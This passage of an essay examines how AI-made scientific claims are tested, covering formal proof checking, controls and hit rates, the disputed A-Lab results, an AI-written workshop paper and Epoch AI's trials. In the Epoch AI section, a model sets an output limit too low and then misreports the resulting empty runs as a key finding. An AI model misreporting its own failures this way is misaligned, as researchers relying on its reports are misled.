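In three of the four cases, the AI system combined published ideas. Scientific American describes this as superhuman patience in assembling puzzle pieces rather than a profound intellectual leap. Critics who take this view usually make one of two arguments. The first is that people deserve most of the credit because they came up with the original ideas. The second is that if a system can only recombine ideas, it will eventually run out of good combinations and have to wait for people to supply new ideas.

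The usual reply is that much human science also combines known ideas, so if such work can't count as discovery, a large part of the history of science can't either. James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953 largely from other people's measurements, including X-ray images from Rosalind Franklin's laboratory. Mikhail Gromov introduced the concept of a sofic group in 1999 as a common generalization of two properties that mathematicians already knew.

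"Merely" combining pieces is also harder than it sounds. Suppose that a field has $N$ relevant papers and that the solution to a problem needs ideas from two of them. The number of pairs is

$$\binom{N}{2} = \frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

There are almost 50 million ways to pair 10,000 papers, and nearly all of the pairs are useless. Combining two ideas into a finding requires choosing a pair that works and then seeing how the ideas fit together. A system that tries millions of pairs and keeps whatever passes a check is doing something different from one that picks the right pair on its tenth attempt, even if the final proofs are identical. Developers could show this difference by reporting the number of attempts.

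The reply that people also recombine answers the argument about credit better than it answers the prediction, because it does not show that AI systems can do everything else that people do. Good combinations will not run out as quickly as critics suggest, since each one can become part of the next. Mathematicians can now use the non-sofic group in further proofs, for example. But people chose the question or decided where to look in all four cases, and none of them shows a system doing that well. Developers of robot models defend remixing in much the same way, and the same reservation applies to their defence.

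### Evidence of more than recombination

The best test would use a model whose training data stops at a known date. For example, researchers could train a model only on text from before 2016 and give it the problem that led to the 2016 paper behind Astra's proof. If the model came up with that paper's idea, it would have supplied a piece of the proof itself. The idea could still be a combination of older ones, so specialists would also have to trace its origins. Such a model would be expensive to train, and later text can still get into the training data through web pages that carry an old date but have since changed.

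Researchers could block an existing model's access to particular papers, which is cheaper than training a new model. The suggested rerun of the co-scientist without the team's 2023 paper is an example. This only excludes material that the model looks up or is given. The model keeps whatever it absorbed in training, which probably includes the most famous ideas in every field.

Once a finding has been made, evidence that it is new would have to come from people with a reason to look for precedents. Mathematicians found the sources of Astra's key step within days of the announcement, partly because some of them had written those sources. If such people looked for a year and found no precedent for a step, it would be a serious candidate for a new idea. The case would be stronger if other researchers then used the step on problems the model had never seen, since a trick that works only once could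 be a lucky result of a very large search.

A system that regularly asked good questions would be even more convincing. One could test this by having specialists rank its questions alongside researchers' questions, without knowing who asked them, and checking some years later which had led to useful research. The co-scientist proposed a hypothesis that the London team had never considered, which is a small step in this direction, but the researchers had still set the problem.

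As with the drugs that C2S-Scale picked, the number of failures matters. OpenAI announced ten solved problems and a total token cost of $2,000, but readers also need to know how many problems Astra attempted. Solving ten out of twelve would suggest a general ability to find what specialists had missed, while solving ten out of several thousand would suggest that a few open problems had solutions close to the published literature and that the model searched long enough to find them. Whether the solutions are correct is a separate question, which depends on proof checking and laboratory tests.

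## How scientific findings made by AI are tested

A new finding can be wrong. It can also be right but owe little to the model, because people supplied the decisive hint or a much simpler method would have given the same answer. Researchers need different experiments to check whether a result is correct and whether the model deserves the credit. The quality of the checks depends on the field. A computer can verify a mathematical proof step by step, while a chemist may spend months making a compound and then disagree with colleagues about what the product is.

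### A proof checked by computer

In November 2026, the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system found the proof on the third day of a run, using a non-public model from Anthropic.

The conjecture concerns polynomials $f$ that take a string of bits, each 0 or 1, and give a number between 0 and 1. The influence of bit $i$ is the squared change in $f$ when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs:

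$$\text{Inf}_i(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(f(x) - f(x^{(i)})\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $x^{(i)}$ is the input $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. PSI gives the example $f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$. Flipping bit 4 always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Bit 3 has an influence of 0.01, and bits 1 and 2 have 0.02 each, since flipping either one changes the value only when the other is 1. The conjecture is that if $f$ has degree $d$ and variance $v$, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of $v/d$, however many bits there are.

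This matters for quantum computing because the probability that a quantum computer outputs yes after reading its input $T$ times is a polynomial of this kind, with degree at most $2T$. An ordinary computer can keep reading the most influential remaining bit until the rest hardly matter, and then predict the quantum computer's answer. So a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer needs.

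Mathematicians had reason to be careful with a proof of this conjecture, because an earlier one by Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein turned out to be fallacious. Aaronson (2019), one of the two people who posed the problem, had welcomed their 19-page proof in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*. He had not yet studied it closely, but it looked clear and used the concepts he expected.

PSI's proof came with a certificate from Lean, a proof assistant. An author writes the proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier theorems. The kernel applies the same checks whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and it rejects the proof if any step fails, however persuasive the argument may be to a human reader.

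Lean does not check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose someone had written the conjecture as "for every $f$ that is not constant, there is a number $c > 0$ such that some bit has influence of at least $c$". Lean would accept a proof of this, but the statement is trivial, because $c$ can depend on $f$. Someone who knows the field has to read the definitions and the final statement, though not every line of the proof.

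Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had proved a special case of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in August 2026, read the whole AI proof and wrote an exposition of it for other specialists. Aaronson (2026) had not yet understood the proof himself, but in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* he gives two reasons for believing it, the Lean certificate and these readers' understanding. The readers can also explain why the argument works, which the certificate can't, and other mathematicians need that explanation to use its ideas elsewhere. Reading and explaining a proof takes time, and Aaronson wonders when anyone will be able to digest all the solutions that AI systems are now producing.

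### Controls, repeats and hit rates

No program can certify a laboratory result the way a proof assistant certifies a proof. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) exclude mathematics from their argument in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* because a proof assistant reports errors within seconds. In materials science, a computer calculation can take hours and gives only an indirect sign of whether a compound is stable. Trying to make the compound can take months, and someone still has to interpret the outcome.

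Biologists and chemists rely on controls and repeats. A control is a comparison in which everything is the same except the thing under test. In the silmitasertib experiments, for example, some cells got only the drug and others only interferon. A positive control uses a substance already known to work, so that researchers notice if the test itself is broken. Repeating an experiment on fresh cells another day tells researchers more than running three samples on one plate, which share the same batch of cells and the same pipetting mistakes. A repeat in another laboratory also shows whether the written procedure is enough to get the result.

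As with silmitasertib, a confirmed result is hard to judge if nobody knows how many candidates the researchers tried. Suppose a model recommends drugs that do nothing at all, and the laboratory test gives a false alarm 5% of the time. With $n$ drugs and $k$ independent tests of each, the chance that at least one useless drug passes every test is

$$1 - \left(1 - 0.05^k\right)^n$$

| Useless drugs tried | Chance that at least one passes a single test | Chance that at least one passes twice |
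|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 20 | 64% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 22% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 92% |

Two successful experiments on a drug would be good evidence if the company had tried only that drug, but almost worthless if it had tried a thousand and published only those two experiments. The calculation also assumes that false alarms are independent. A drug that glows under the microscope will cause a false alarm every time the same test is repeated, so a good confirmation uses a different method of measurement.

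The remedy is to report the hit rate, the share of tested candidates that worked. OpenAI did this in November 2026 for proteins designed with its GPT-6.2 model. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) reports that 35 of the 322 proteins made in the laboratory attached to their targets, a hit rate of 11% (95% confidence interval roughly 8% to 15%).

OpenAI's 11% success rate is at the low end of the range reported for BindCraft, a specialized program for designing such proteins, which is 10% to 100% depending on the target. The targets differ, however, and the result is surprising mainly because a general model can do this at all. Attaching to a target is only a first step towards a medicine, which must also be safe and have a useful effect once attached.

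In the fairest comparison, the laboratory tests the model's candidates mixed with an equal number chosen at random or by a simple method, without knowing which are which. Even 20 candidates from each method can be too few to show a difference. If 6 of the model's 20 picks work and 1 of 20 random picks does, a gap at least as large in either direction would arise about 9% of the time between two equally good methods.

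### Robots that run the experiments

In an autonomous laboratory, a model chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. Daniil Boiko, Robert MacKnight and Gabe Gomes of Carnegie Mellon University made an early claim about language models in this role in *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (2023). They connected GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, to web search, manuals for laboratory equipment, a program for running code and a robot that dispenses liquids.

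The researchers asked the system to carry out two well-known reactions that join carbon-based molecules, the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings. It looked up suitable conditions, chose among the available chemicals, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's instructions. When the code failed because it used the wrong command for the heating module, the system consulted the manual and corrected the code. Chemical analysis then showed signs of both expected products. People moved the plates between machines by hand but did not make the decisions.

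Running a chemistry robot was an emergent ability of GPT-4 in the sense that nobody had explicitly trained it to do so. But the chemistry was standard textbook material, and the experiment tested whether the system could carry out known procedures, not whether it could make discoveries. The title of the later version published in *Nature* referred to "autonomous chemical research", without the word "emergent".

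The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory aimed to discover new inorganic compounds. Its software picked recipes for compounds listed in a database as predicted to be stable, robots mixed and heated the powders, and another program identified the products. In late 2023 the team reported that the lab had made 43 of 58 targeted new compounds in 17 days, an apparent success rate of 74%.

The dispute was over how the A-Lab determined whether it had made the compounds it was aiming for. It used X-ray diffraction, in which a crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on the spacing of its atoms. Software compared the measured pattern with the one calculated for the predicted compound. A group of chemists including Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London re-examined all 43 products. They found four recurring errors and concluded that "no new materials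 have been discovered in that work", as 404 Media (2024) reported.

The automatic matching was unreliable and sometimes accepted a poor fit. The predictions also placed each element at its own position in the crystal, but in real crystals two similar metals often share positions at random. The disordered version can give nearly the same X-ray pattern as the predicted one, and in many cases chemists had already made it. The A-Lab may therefore have produced a real compound but misidentified it.

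The exchange ended without agreement. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley project, conceded that a person could have analysed the X-ray data better, but he defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. The critics published their analysis in a scientific journal in March 2024. Nobody seriously disputed that robots had followed a model's recipes around the clock and learned from failed attempts. The count of new materials is much harder to defend, since a success rate such as the 74% is only as reliable as the test used to identify successes.

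Google had promoted the A-Lab alongside its own model GNoME, which predicted 2.2 million crystals, 380,000 of them stable. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri of the University of California, Santa Barbara took a random sample of the stable ones and found none that was at once credible, useful and novel. Palgrave pointed to predictions such as H₂O₁₁, which he thought most high-school students would question. Google told 404 Media that it stood by its claims and that scientists had independently made hundreds of the compounds. Bisht and colleagues give the number as 736. The success rate is unknown without the number of attempts. The 736 compounds are 0.03% of all the predictions, but nobody has tried to make most of the others.

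More recent laboratory results have relied on simpler measures of success. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 mixtures for producing a protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's robots tested the mixtures, and the model used the results to plan the next round. The protein ended up costing 40% less to make than with the best earlier method. Cost and yield are easy to measure, so this claim is less open to disputes like the one over the A-Lab. But the work optimized a known process for one protein and didn't depend on identifying anything unknown.

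In 2025, the research organization FutureHouse announced Robin, a system that proposed using ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, to treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed the experiments and analysed the data, while people did the laboratory work. Bisht and colleagues note that people also specified the problem and the criteria for success. The evidence comes from cells in a dish, and only trials in patients could show whether the drug helps.

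### An AI-written paper that passed peer review

Scientists also rely on peer review, in which other researchers read a paper before publication. In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI tested whether papers written by its system, The AI Scientist-v2, could pass peer review. With the organizers' consent, it submitted three to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones. They gave one of the three papers scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance. Sakana AI then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

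The paper reported a negative result. The system had added a penalty during training to make small networks better at combining what they had learned, but the penalty did not help. Sakana AI's own staff then found faults that the reviewers had let through. The paper credited the wrong authors with a well-known type of network and did not make clear which part of the network the penalty applied to. Some test examples also appeared in the training data, which is a serious flaw in a study of whether a network can handle new combinations.

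The acceptance is less impressive than it sounds, because workshops at such conferences accept roughly two-thirds of submissions, while the main conferences accept about a quarter. Sakana AI judged none of its three papers good enough for the main conference, and its staff had picked those three from a larger number that the system wrote. Reviewers mostly judge whether a paper is clear, plausible and interesting, and they rarely rerun its code. A language model is good at writing plausible text, so passing peer review is weaker evidence for its papers than for those of a careful researcher.

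Checking a report one statement at a time gives readers more information. In 2025, the developers of Kosmos, an AI system that analyses datasets and reads papers for hours at a time, had independent scientists check its reports this way. They judged 79% of the statements accurate overall, but only 58% of the interpretations, which are usually what people remember from a paper.

### Whether the model did the work

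When a result holds up, researchers next need to find out where it came from, because the model may have memorized an answer that was already published. To rule this out, they can ask about results that appeared only after the model's training cutoff (the date of the latest text in its training data) and block its access to the web.

Biologists used a similar test before language models existed. Every two years since 1994, the organizers of the CASP competition have collected proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not released, and challenged others to predict the structures. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin in 2020, and memorization could not explain the result because the structures had not been released.

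In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo and colleagues (2024) gave language models and neuroscientists two versions of a recent abstract, one real and one with the findings changed. The models picked the real one 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%. The researchers checked for signs that the models had memorized the abstracts and found none. But choosing between two finished abstracts is much easier than proposing an experiment, and the wording may have helped the models.

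Cutoff dates are imprecise, because a result published in June may have appeared in a preprint in January and a conference talk the previous autumn. The choice of questions can also reveal the answers, because researchers mostly publish the effects they find. If every question in a test is about a drug that worked, a model that always predicts success gets full marks, so a good test includes experiments that found no effect. Unpublished results, like the one the London team used with Google's co-scientist, avoid the problem of early leaks.

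Human hints are harder to exclude, since researchers often don't notice they are giving them. Choosing a dataset, rejecting a bad first answer or asking "are you sure?" can all steer a model towards the solution. To check for this, researchers can save the full record of a session, run the same model several times with only the original question, and then add the hints back one at a time. If the finding appears only after a certain hint, the person who gave it deserves a good part of the credit.

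The software around the model may also have contributed to the proof. Aaronson doesn't know how much came from PSI's system and how much from the Anthropic model inside it. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight scientific fields, in which the choice of model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the surrounding software for only 1.5%. This suggests the model usually matters far more, but these figures are averages over ordinary tasks and may not apply to a system built for one very hard problem. Running the same model without PSI's software would test the software's contribution directly.

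*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by the evaluation organization METR, describes another way to isolate a model's contribution. METR randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone the same task of making a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Without random assignment, skilled researchers might have chosen the better model, and the effect of their skill would have been attributed to the model. The pilot covers one task and compares two models, so it doesn't measure how people with a model would compare with people working alone.

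Simple baselines can show that a complex model was unnecessary, as linear formulas did for models of single cells. They can also expose errors in the test. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found 294 papers in 17 fields affected by data leakage, where information about the test answers gets into training. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors in studies that predict civil wars, complex models lost their advantage over much older statistical methods. Other models got top scores on questions about chest X-rays without receiving the X-rays. They must have picked up patterns in the wording, much as some robot models succeed with a blank instruction.

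Another AI model can also serve as a baseline, but its agreement is not independent confirmation. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four companies to propose new hypotheses based on about 100 papers in materials science and biology. On a scale of similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum, hypotheses from different companies' models averaged 0.64 for the materials papers, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from a single model. Asking ten models once each instead of one model ten times raised the effective number of distinct hypotheses only from 2.9 to 3.6. Models that propose the same idea may have learned from the same literature.

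### Six models at Epoch AI

The research group Epoch AI has tested how much models can do with no human help, using tasks from its own work. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks. The tasks included graphic design, interactive data tools, short research reports, analysis of AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model was given its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee, and one attempt per task.

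*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its staff. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgement. In a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then wrongly reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A single run with a higher limit would have revealed the mistake.

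That kind of error seems to be common. In the study of 25,000 runs that Bisht and colleagues cite, agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised their conclusions after contrary evidence in only 26% of cases. Such errors are worse for a scientific claim than failing to finish, because the report can look complete.

Epoch AI repeated the trial in November with six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of ordinary benchmarks.

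The trial has limits as a test of scientific ability. Several tasks have little to do with science, a single attempt at each task leaves a lot to chance, and a researcher using a model would normally correct it. Epoch AI also removes tasks once models can do them, so the average score understates progress. Hong and colleagues, for example, dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Still, models do worse at unaided research than their benchmark scores suggest, so it is risky to infer from a model's high test scores that it worked alone.

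### Registering hypotheses before testing

Few of these checks help if developers can run thousands of experiments and publish only the successes. Bisht and colleagues propose a central public register in which every AI system would have to record its hypotheses, in machine-readable form, before any simulation or automated laboratory test begins. Regulators and journals already require registration for clinical trials. Researchers in other fields have resisted it, partly because of the extra work, but an AI system could file entries automatically, so any omission would have to be deliberate.

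The register would show how many hypotheses an AI system had tested, a number missing from many claims about AI discoveries. If a system registered 1,000 hypotheses and confirmed 50 of them at the usual 5% level, readers would see that chance alone could explain all 50. They could insist on a much stricter threshold, such as 0.005% for each hypothesis. The failures would also be useful, because journals rarely publish them and models are therefore seldom trained on them. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a model trained partly on failed chemical syntheses chose conditions for new ones better than experienced chemists did.

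A register would not stop a company from testing ideas privately and then registering only those that had worked. Bisht and colleagues acknowledge that it would be difficult to get everyone to agree to a register and comply with it, and a drug company has a reason to keep its best candidates secret. The company could protect that secrecy by filing a dated, encrypted hypothesis and revealing it later. But it could then file a thousand hypotheses and reveal only the one that succeeded, so the register would also have to show how many each company had never revealed.
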